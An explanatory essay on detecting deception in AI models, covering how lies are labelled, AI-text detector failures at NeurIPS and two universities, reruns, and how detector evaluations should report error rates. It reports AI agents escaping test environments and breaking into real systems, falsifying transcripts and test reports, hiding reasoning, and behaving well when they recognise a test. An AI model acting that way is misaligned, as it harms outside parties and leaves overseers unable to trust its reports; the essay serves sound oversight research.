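**One option is to detect known falsehoods and ignore intent.** Examples of falsehoods are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception, and a developer could use a falsehood detector on a model's answers to follow-up questions. That might help with misleading truths too. If the examiner had pressed Bronston about personal accounts, he would have had to admit to one, refuse to answer or lie. But this approach requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that its answer is false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line in a story should count as a falsehood.

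**Labels can come from the model's written reasoning.** If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, there is little doubt about the label. But any deception it doesn't write down will be labelled honest. A detector could then do well by looking for talk of deception, and nobody would know whether it could catch a model that didn't write down its plans. Current models need written reasoning for their most complicated schemes, but future ones may be able to plan without it or write it in a hidden code.

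Cooney and colleagues encountered this bias with 13 models they had trained to hide something. They removed training examples whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. A judge that could read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The other three detectors had medians between 0.50 and 0.65, down from 0.81–0.85 when the same base models lied because a prompt encouraged them to. Cooney and colleagues say the judge did best partly because of how they selected the examples.

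Researchers can try to **train a model to lie**, but fine-tuning changes what a model does, not necessarily what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues had this doubt about most of the seven families of such models that they examined.

Researchers can look for such a belief indirectly. Some of these models learn to treat the user as a woman while denying that they know the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues asked them to translate sentences such as "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective shows whether the speaker is male or female. An earlier model, trained to assume that the user was female, still assumed a man on 23% of such questions. The researchers' own models used the intended gender in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen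 3.6. The researchers didn't expect 100%, because a good answer can sometimes avoid gender.

This kind of check is partly circular. To show that a model secretly believes something, researchers have to get the belief out of it, which is already a form of lie detection. The tests therefore include only lies that at least one method can expose, and these may be easier to catch than other lies.

**Researchers can study cases that nobody set up.** In ordinary conversation a model only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, no action shows which statement it believes. An AI agent that edits files or runs tests leaves better evidence. But natural cases usually have more possible explanations than designed ones, and Smith and colleagues think current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

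*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes one of the best natural cases so far. China's Qwen models often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. Training one of them on general honesty data raised the share of relevant facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. That data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have learned those facts.

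That is good evidence of knowledge but not of intent. Training may have given the model a reflex to repeat the official line. The researchers also labelled answers by comparing them with facts from an uncensored model, so an ordinary mistake could count as untruthful. Their results are still useful for catching false answers, because the censored model did almost as well as the uncensored one when asked to judge its own replies as if another model had written them.

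Another option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope they also work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can check whether they do without some confirmed examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim the approach will fail. It would also require different deceptions to have something in common inside the model. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, but it needs no stored rule for this, because each move can come from a fresh search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior with no single internal cause that a probe could find.

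Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that wouldn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards bluffing, and only one has a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. But it might be relying on a cue specific to the game. In Werewolf, some players have a secret role that gives them a reason to lie, so a detector could do well just by recognising who has the role.

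### Can developers copy the repair that worked for text detectors?

Pangram's developers improved their detector by searching millions of human texts for false alarms and training on them. If deception is rare, developers of deception detectors can do something similar with everyday conversations by treating every reply as honest, collecting the replies that the detector flags, and training it not to flag them.

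Some of those replies really will be deceptive, and training on them would teach the detector to ignore deception. The share that are deceptive is the detector's precision, which in this case should be as low as possible. For a detector that catches 95% of deceptive replies, the share of wrong labels in the new training data would be:

| False positive rate | If 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive | If 1 reply in 100 is deceptive |
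|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 99% |

The method works well at first if deception is very rare, but the labels get worse as the detector improves. Pangram's search cut its false alarms about a hundredfold, and its labels stayed reliable because of the texts' age. A deception detector that improved as much would end up with many real deceptions in its training data. A reviewer could check the flagged replies first, but without a log or known fact to check them against, the reviewer would again have to guess what the model believed.

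Assuming that a model is honest is safest when nobody has reason to suspect it. If a model is suspected of scheming, nobody knows how often it deceives, and even its most ordinary-looking replies might be part of the deception. Developers could instead use conversations with an older model they trust, but this helps mainly with judges that read text. A probe depends on the activations of a particular model, and Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for each model.

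Examples of deception are even harder to obtain. Pangram's developers could generate as many machine-written counterparts as they needed, but researchers cannot get examples of strategic deception by asking a model to deceive, because a model that deceives on request may only be following instructions.

### Is a lie detector useful if nobody can establish intent?

Many researchers think these difficulties matter less than Smith and colleagues suggest. Hopkins and colleagues argue that if a model contradicts what it said in a neutral setting and stands by the contradiction when challenged, something has gone wrong, whether or not anyone calls it lying. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI argues that developers can't trust safety tests to show how a model is disposed to behave unless they can detect deception. A detector would make those tests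 more informative if it exposed some false answers, even if it couldn't distinguish strategic ones from reflexive ones.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a "weak hope" and a "strong hope" for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, and can be useful even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. Researchers can test such a detector by planting a harmful behaviour in a model and seeing whether the detector helps someone find it. They don't need to prove what the model believes. Under the strong hope, a detector would support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal". Cooney and colleagues think the weak hope is plausible, but consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods.

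Smith and colleagues partly agree. They support work on detecting specific bad behaviour in current models, such as changing tests to pass them, but they don't think researchers would learn much about strategic deception from succeeding at it.

The weak hope is enough for a developer who wants to catch a coding assistant that falsely reports that all its tests have passed, because the report needs correcting whatever the assistant intended. Intent matters more for predicting what the assistant will do next. If the false report was a reflex, similar tasks should trigger it again, so the developer can reproduce it and train it away. If it was a strategy, the assistant may report honestly whenever it expects someone to check.

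## What should follow when a detector raises an alarm?

Someone who receives an alarm usually has to decide what to do before anyone can establish what the model intended. Conferences and universities face a similar decision when a text detector flags a paper or an essay, and some have handled it much better than others.

### A conference rejects 178 papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. For 2026, the organisers told authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. They then screened the submissions with Pangram. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it was rejecting 178 papers (18.4%) without review and asking for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) complied with the rule.

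Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags, so a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote every word. With these default windows, 42.7% of the submissions scored 90% or more.

The organisers worried that a large window could exaggerate the use of AI. Suppose a person wrote half of a 300-word window and a model wrote the other half. If Pangram flags the window, all 300 words count towards the score. If the same text were split into three 100-word windows, Pangram might flag only one or two of them. When the organisers switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

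Part of that fall came from missed AI text, because a short window gives the detector less evidence. The organisers tested this on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows. If AI had written every word of the papers in the original 42.7%, and Pangram had missed three in ten of them, about 30% of submissions would still have scored 90% or more. The actual figure was less than half of that, so many of the papers probably mixed human and AI writing. This estimate rests on only ten test papers, though.

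The organisers chose the 100-word windows and combined the scores with other information:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors said they hadn't used AI, or left out the declaration | Rejected | 22 |
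| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The 12.7% of papers in the last row are not the same 12.7% that scored 90% or more. Only 77 papers appear in the first row, presumably because the organisers counted other high scorers under a different rule.

Authors in the last row could submit a version history showing the paper before and after their main AI edits. They had to show that AI had added no substantive content and that people had checked the result. Authors normally could not appeal the 178 rejections.

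### How good were the checks?

As a control, the organisers ran Pangram with its default windows on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. Those papers resemble position papers and predate ChatGPT. None scored 50% or more. If 2% of human-written papers scored that high, a sample of 159 would contain none of them about 4% of the time, so a rate much above 2% is unlikely. A 2% rate would mean about 19 false positives among 969 human-written submissions. Audits of Pangram found a false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean fewer than one.

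Papers from 2022 can't show how the detector treats authors who used AI in permitted ways. To test that, the organisers took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in various ways, from proofreading to rewriting the argument. Pangram flagged none of the permitted changes and flagged the clearly forbidden ones. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less of the text.

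Ten passages are too few to rule out frequent errors. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all proofread passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. But to wrongly give a paper a score of 90%, the detector would have to make the same mistake throughout it, which is most likely if the author had a chatbot copy-edit the whole paper.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which Pangram flagged 64% of research abstracts after light AI editing. That test used a lower threshold, and the two sets of editing instructions may have produced different amounts of rewriting. Running both tests on the same texts would show which difference matters.

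Some of the further conditions are weaker evidence than they seem. An honest author whose paper wrongly scored 50% would have truthfully declared that no AI was involved, and under the rule that declaration would have become grounds for rejection. A second flagged paper by the same author adds little evidence if the detector wrongly flags that author's style as AI writing.

### Is AI writing the right thing to punish?

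The organisers argue that AI-written text can be slick but depart from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it. Some authors do check every line, but reviewers can't tell which ones, so the organisers put the burden of proof on the authors.

Critics of such screening say that what matters is who controlled the ideas. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, makes the disagreement precise by dividing authors into three types. Type A authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing. Type B authors leave much of both to AI, and type C authors have their own ideas but let AI write them up. Pangram flags nearly all papers by types B and C and almost none by type A. If $p_B$ and $p_C$ are their shares of all authors, then

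$$P(B \mid \text{flag}) \approx \frac{p_B}{p_B + p_C}.$$

Suppose a conference wants to reject only papers by type B authors. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and $c_{FN}$ the cost of passing an unacceptable one. Rejecting on the flag alone is worthwhile if

$$P(B \mid \text{flag}) > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, two-thirds of flagged papers come from type B. If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful pass, the threshold for rejecting a flagged paper is also two-thirds, so the decision could go either way. If type C's share rises to 25%, only 62% of flagged papers come from type B, and the conference should look for more evidence. It should also do so if type C's share stays at 20% but a wrongful rejection is three times as bad as a wrongful pass.

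These shares are guesses, as Jessica says, but the model explains why people can agree about Pangram's accuracy and still disagree about the rejections. The NeurIPS rule forbids what type C authors do, so a flag is strong evidence of a breach but much weaker evidence that nobody thought the paper through.

Jessica thinks the flood of questionable AI papers is currently a bigger threat than discouraging AI writing, but warns that screening may lead authors to focus on removing signs of AI. One commenter on the post objected that the harm an error does varies from paper to paper. Another suggested that Pangram could profit from false positives, because worried authors would pay to check their own work.

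### Two universities accuse their students

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay that Turnitin rated 100% AI-generated. Newby, who is autistic, had worked on it with a tutor from a university support programme. He denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that rated the essay human-written. The university found against him and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newsday reported that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. His family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

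In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Nassau County judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding on 28 January and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. Marber gave several reasons. The professor who accused Newby had later sent an email encouraging him to contest the finding, and Marber thought this email undermined the charge. The official who issued the decision hadn't considered the other detectors' results, and he also ruled on the appeal. The university had also denied Newby his choice of adviser, which its own rules promised.

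The ruling doesn't settle whether Newby used AI or how accurate Turnitin is. The university had some other evidence, since the professor thought the essay didn't sound like Newby and said Newby had admitted using Grammarly, which Newby disputes. The two detector results in Newby's favour weren't strong evidence, because detectors can miss AI text. But when one detector reports 100% and two others report 0%, someone has to find out why.

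Australian Catholic University (ACU) had a similar problem on a larger scale. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

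The two accounts don't fit together. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. There could have been at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, far fewer than the 4,500 referrals the university didn't dismiss. Either some of the figures are wrong or most referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. Either way, outsiders can't tell how many accused students were innocent.

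ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* sensibly told staff not to use a Turnitin flag as the sole evidence for an allegation, and to look for other signs such as invented references. The university said it immediately dismissed any case with no other evidence. But documents that Bergin describes indicate that it regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone, and its officers asked students for their notes and internet search histories. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, with her transcript marked "results withheld", and believes this helped keep her from getting a graduate job. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

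The three institutions differed in what they knew and in how they treated the people they accused:

| | Evidence besides the score | Error rate on similar text | Chance to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | None for 77 rejected papers, some for the other 101 | Tested on 159 old papers and ten edited passages | Before the decision for 123 papers, normally none for 178 |
| Adelphi | The professor's judgement and a disputed admission | None cited in the ruling | Yes, but the same official ruled on the appeal |
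| ACU | Required by the guidance but often missing, according to Bergin | None cited in the guidance | Yes, but with long delays and the burden on students |

NeurIPS can best defend what it did, mainly because it tested the detector on similar papers before acting and published its thresholds. The weakest part of its process is that the 178 had no appeal. Washington State's rule that a detector's result alone can't support a case would have protected some of ACU's students, but only if staff had applied it before accusing them.

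### The costs of false alarms and misses by models

A developer who receives an alarm about a model can look for other evidence, such as an execution log, and can measure the detector's error rate on similar honest replies. Even so, a false alarm may take up days of staff time, delay a release, or deprive users of honest answers. A cap on the false positive rate limits how often false alarms happen, but not how much harm each one does.

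Jessica's decision rule works here too, and it suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. In this invented example, failing to act on a real case costs 1,000 units:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Worthwhile if the chance of real deception exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone read the transcript | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pause the agent until someone has read it | 50 | 4.8% |
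| Delay the model's release | 1,000 | 50% |

If only one response in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of the alarms from even a good detector may be false. An alarm therefore justifies reading the transcript, but no further action until the reader finds other evidence.

Frequent false alarms also make people less careful. Suppose 99 of every 100 alarms are false, so reviewers start to skim and recognise only half of the real cases flagged. If the detector flags 95% of deceptive responses, the reviewers will act on 47.5% of all deceptive responses. With a stricter threshold, the detector might flag only 70%, but reviewers who stayed alert enough to recognise 90% of those would act on 63%.

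A miss can do much more harm. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitor that OpenAI now uses to read models' written reasoning wasn't running at the time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

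Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar gap. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had left out. A different threshold wouldn't have prevented either miss, because nobody had run a detector on the material.

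Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then checked those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people about 767,000 hours, so an automated second check was the only practical option.

But in that check, a Claude model judged the work of other Claude models, and Anthropic, which makes them, decided what counted as serious. This resembles the Adelphi official ruling on an appeal against his own decision. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

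### Running the model again

A student can't prove much by rewriting a disputed essay under supervision. The student already knows the subject and the first version, and may write worse under pressure, so neither a similar essay nor a different one would show who wrote the original.

A developer can return a model to the moment before the flagged reply, with the same conversation and no memory of what it did next. The developer can then change one condition and let it continue. Take the coding assistant that reported that all forty tests had passed when two had failed. Two changes would help separate three explanations:

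| Change | It misread the log | It reports success by habit | It wants to fool the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the two failures at the top of the log | False reports mostly stop | They continue | They continue |
| Say that another program will recheck every test | They continue | They continue | They mostly stop |

The warning about a recheck might also make a careless model read the log more closely. The developer can allow for this by giving the warning when the failures are at the top of the log, where the model is unlikely to overlook them.

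Models choose their words partly at random, so each condition needs many runs. If the assistant made a false report in 20 of 50 ordinary runs and 4 of 50 runs with the warning, chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The developer would then have good evidence, which a single transcript can't provide, that the assistant's honesty depended on whether it expected a check.

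A real incident also shows why checking one run isn't enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's scope and affected real people and organisations. Someone who checked one run at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

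Reruns could also help explain the four break-ins that Anthropic found. In those tests Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Repeating the tests on simulated systems, while telling Claude clearly that they were real, would show how much the mistaken instruction mattered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

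Good behaviour in reruns doesn't clear a model. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 50 reruns have only about a 5% chance of reproducing the behaviour. A model may also behave well because it realises that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

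Investigators also need access to the model. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry reports that the investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and that METR found small falsifications by the agents in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. A transcript alone may be incomplete or altered, so investigators need to be able to rerun the model. For that, the developer has to save the model itself, the full conversation and the state of any tools.

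### What developers rely on now

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes automated monitors as the main form of oversight for AI agents working inside AI companies, and notes that companies often build them from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators test whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent and can be trusted. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, but many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

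Most of this monitoring relies on what models write, which may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more work into tools that read a model's activations, to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to investigate its causes afterwards.

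Some of these tools already feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, their alarms are better used to decide which logs to check and which runs to repeat than to block a user or condemn a model. Developers may find this harder to stick to if written reasoning keeps getting less informative, because they would have less independent evidence to check the alarms against.

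## What should an evaluation of a deception detector report?

A developer who can't check every alarm has to rely on what an evaluation found about the detector's errors. Published evaluations usually give an AUROC, and sometimes the share of deceptive replies that the detector catches at a threshold based on ordinary chat. They rarely give the false positive rate on honest replies that resemble deceptive ones. Researchers could use data they already have to report much of the missing information. The rest requires more test cases and more care about when each decision is made.

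### Choose the false positive rate first

Researchers should decide on the highest false positive rate they will accept before they see any of the detector's scores. If they decide afterwards, they can pick the rate at which their detector looks best.

The right maximum false positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm and on how many cases the detector will check. Suppose a company's AI agents complete 20,000 tasks a day and its reviewers have time to read 100 transcripts. If deception is rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, so the detector can flag at most about 0.5% of honest tasks. The rate per turn would have to be much lower.

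A low false-positive rate per text can produce a much higher rate per person. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth repeats a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about a detector that wrongly flags one text in 10,000. If students submit 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years and instructors run them all through the detector, it will falsely flag 5% to 10% of students at least once. To keep that share below 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only one text in 50,000 to 100,000.

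Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call such a maximum a policy cap. For a cap $\alpha$, each detector gets the lowest threshold that respects it:

$$\tau_\alpha = \min\{\tau : \mathrm{FPR}(\tau) \le \alpha\}.$$

The evaluator then compares the detectors by how much AI text each one misses at its own threshold, rather than by raw scores, since 0.7 from one company's detector doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another's. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes a last step, in which the institution checks that it can also accept the share of AI text missed.

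To try the method out, Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text, with similar length and content. These are the shares of AI text that three commercial detectors missed, with each range covering the four models:

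| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.0–2.1% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 7.5–51% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |

A fourth detector, an old open model trained on GPT-2's output, missed more than 99% at all three caps.

GPTZero caught nearly all the AI texts when the cap on false positives was 1%, and none when it was 0.5%. It flagged the same 0.71% of human texts, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those texts apparently shared the top score with most of the AI texts, so GPTZero could flag fewer of them only by flagging nothing. Its AUROC was still at least 0.96 for every model and type of text. The cap also determined which detector came second. At 0.5%, Originality.ai beat GPTZero on the output of all four models, but at 1% GPTZero did better on three of them. Someone who chose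 the cap after seeing these results could have used it to favor either detector.

These GPTZero figures are from 2025, and the detector did much better in Epoch AI's 2026 test.

### Report how much the detector catches at that rate

A deception evaluation should give the TPR at the cap, the number of cases behind it and a confidence interval. If a detector catches a share $\hat p$ of $n$ deceptive cases, a common choice is the Wilson interval,

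$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 21 of 37 falsified runs. Its TPR of 56.8% has an interval from 41% to 71%, so the probe might miss well over half of such runs or fewer than a third. To measure a TPR near 50% to within five percentage points, researchers need almost 400 deceptive cases, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

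The AUROC belongs beside the TPR because it helps show whether a bad result comes from a misplaced threshold or a poor ranking.

### Test enough honest cases

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If its true false positive rate is $F$, the chance of no false alarm in $n$ independent honest cases is $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $F$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

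$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 human passages, so the limit for each is about 0.6%. This is a good result, but it can't confirm a claim of 0.1%, for which a tester would need about 3,000 clean cases. A few false alarms raise the requirement:

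| False alarms in the test | Honest cases needed to show an FPR below 1% | Honest cases needed to show an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

By this standard, even Jabarian and Imas's sample of 1,992 human texts is too small to test their strictest cap, a false positive rate of 0.01%. Under that cap, Pangram flagged one human text, or 0.05% of the sample. Showing that a detector meets the cap would take about 30,000 human texts.

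Researchers should report these numbers for every group they want to make a claim about, and results from small groups can be nearly uninformative. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, and Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews and was zero on news. But the miss rates for news are all multiples of one-ninth, so there were apparently only nine news passages. With no false positives in nine passages, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 28%.

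The cases also have to be independent. If researchers sample 30 replies to each of 100 prompts, something in a prompt may cause the detector to flag all 30 replies to it. In the worst case, the 3,000 replies provide only as much information as 100 independent cases, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. Researchers should report the number of prompts as well as the number of replies, and use more prompts with fewer replies to each.

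### Match honest cases to the deceptive ones

A detector can pass a test by recognising the scenario, the instruction or the form of the reply. To prevent this, researchers need honest replies from the same model in the same scenarios. If the model lies in only some runs of a scenario, they can take the honest replies from the other runs, which use the same prompt. If it lies every time, they can remove its reason for lying and change as little else as possible.

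Evaluations should also include the kinds of honest replies that earlier detectors have wrongly flagged as deceptive, such as fiction, truthful denials, confessions of past deception and correct answers that break an instruction. They should report the false positive rate on ordinary chat separately, because combining many easy chat replies with a few hundred difficult replies can hide many errors on the difficult ones.

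An easy way to check the matching is to score a crude rule on the same test, such as one based only on the reply's length or its first few words. On the Liars' Bench questions about hazardous knowledge, testing a rule that checked only for denials would have shown researchers that the main probe's score might reflect only wording.

### Give results by language, topic and persona

An evaluation should report the number of honest replies and false alarms for each group, using the same threshold for all groups. To keep the content the same across languages and dialects, researchers can translate or rephrase one set of questions and have fluent speakers check the result. For personas, they can ask the same factual questions with and without giving the model a character to play, and keep only the truthful replies.

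When an evaluation compares many groups, some may look bad by chance. Suppose a detector has a true false positive rate of 1% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 300 honest replies. There is about an even chance that at least one group will show seven or more false alarms, a rate of at least 2.3%. Researchers should collect new replies for any group that stands out before they conclude that the detector treats it differently.

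### Keep some types of lie out of training

If researchers split their examples at random, the detector is tested on the same types of lie it learned from. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors did much worse on types left out of training. An evaluation should therefore leave whole types, such as sandbagging or sycophancy, out of training and report the score for each one. The mean alone isn't enough, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on two types and 0.35 on a third still averages 0.75.

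Nobody should use those types to choose the probe's layer, its training instructions or the judge's prompt either, because each choice adapts the detector to them. The results for Natarajan and colleagues' best instruction pairs have this weakness. Hidden test sets from other teams, as in *Aletheia's Quest*, prevent such tuning.

### Freeze the threshold

Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold on the same texts they used to measure its errors. This is fine for comparing detectors, but a user will apply the threshold to new cases. A deception evaluation needs one set of cases for training, another for setting the threshold and a third for testing.

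The dataset used to choose the threshold has to be large. If it contains 300 honest replies and the threshold flags three of them, the true false positive rate could easily be from 0.2% to 2.4%. With 10,000 replies and 100 flags, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Before the test, the researchers should publish the threshold, the code and the exact version of the detector. Cooney and colleagues could correct the threshold of Apollo Research's probe only because Apollo had released its code. Requarth describes a study that used Pangram and called three opinion articles AI-generated. When James Taranto, a *Wall Street Journal* editor, ran the same articles through Pangram's website, it rated one entirely human and another 44% AI, and only the third was still 100% AI. The study's own database gave different labels again. A newer version of Pangram or slightly different copies of the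 articles may have contributed to these differences, but readers can't tell without a record of the version and text used each time.

If the frozen threshold works badly on some material, researchers can also report a second result with the threshold reset for that material. They should label this result clearly, because someone using the detector may not have the replies known to be honest that are needed to reset it.

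### Audit the labels

Wrong labels limit how low a false positive rate anyone can measure. If a share $e$ of the cases labelled honest are really deceptive, the measured rate is

$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)F + eT.$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive replies and flags only 0.1% of honest ones. If 2% of the replies labeled honest in the test are actually deceptive, its measured false positive rate will be about 2%, roughly 20 times the true rate.

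To find such errors, two reviewers who can't see the detector's scores should check a random sample of the examples labelled honest and of those labelled deceptive. They should ask whether the model was playing a character, whether the prompt changed what it believed, and whether the label relies on written reasoning. The evaluation should report how often the reviewers disagreed with the label and with each other. The 3/n rule applies here too, so if the reviewers find no errors in 200 honest labels, up to 1.5% of the rest could still be wrong.

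Checking only the cases labelled honest that the detector flagged corrects the labelling mistakes that lower the detector's score but leaves those that raise it, such as a lie labelled honest that the detector also missed. Evaluators may be tempted to do this because there are fewer such cases to check.

Researchers also need to repeat the audit for each new model. Smith and colleagues point out that a scenario designed for one model may produce quite different replies from another, so anyone who borrows a test set should read some of the replies before trusting the labels.

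### Compare the detector with a plain judge

A probe is worth having if it catches deception that a reader of the transcript would miss. An evaluation should therefore compare the probe with a language model that reads only the transcript, using the same cases and the same false positive rate. EleutherAI's improvements to its judge showed that the language model's prompt should get as much work as the probe.

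The evaluation should compare the probe and the judge case by case. Suppose that out of 200 lies the probe catches 150 and the judge 140, with 120 caught by both. Then the probe alone catches 30 and the judge alone 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so the probe's lead is weak evidence that it is better. But together they catch 170, which could justify running both. The researchers would then have to make each threshold stricter to keep the pair within the cap, and count again.

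### An invented example

One detector does very well on most of these checks. Its developers set the threshold on separate data, accepting a false positive rate of up to 1%, and then froze it. The labels are correct. The overall AUROC is 0.985, and the detector catches far more lies than a plain judge does.

| Replies | Honest | False alarms | FPR | Deceptive | Caught | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
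| English, everyday questions | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| English, coding | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| English, fiction and role-play | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| Spanish | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Hindi | 100 | 31 | 31% | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% | 1,000 | 932 | 93% |

The overall false positive rate of 0.6% is well within the cap, but the detector flags almost a third of honest Hindi replies, which only the results by language show. The detector gives high scores to almost everything in Hindi, so its true positive rate for Hindi looks excellent even though its false positive rate is terrible.

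The overall false positive rate also depends on who uses the model. If 20% of honest replies were in Hindi instead of 1%, the rate would be about 6.4%.

The detector raised false alarms on 31% of 100 honest Hindi replies. The interval runs from 23% to 41%, so this sample is large enough to show that the rate exceeds the cap. For Spanish, three false alarms in 300 replies give an interval from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the sample is too small to show whether the detector meets the cap. The developers could set a separate threshold for Hindi, but they would need many more than 100 honest Hindi replies to choose one that gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

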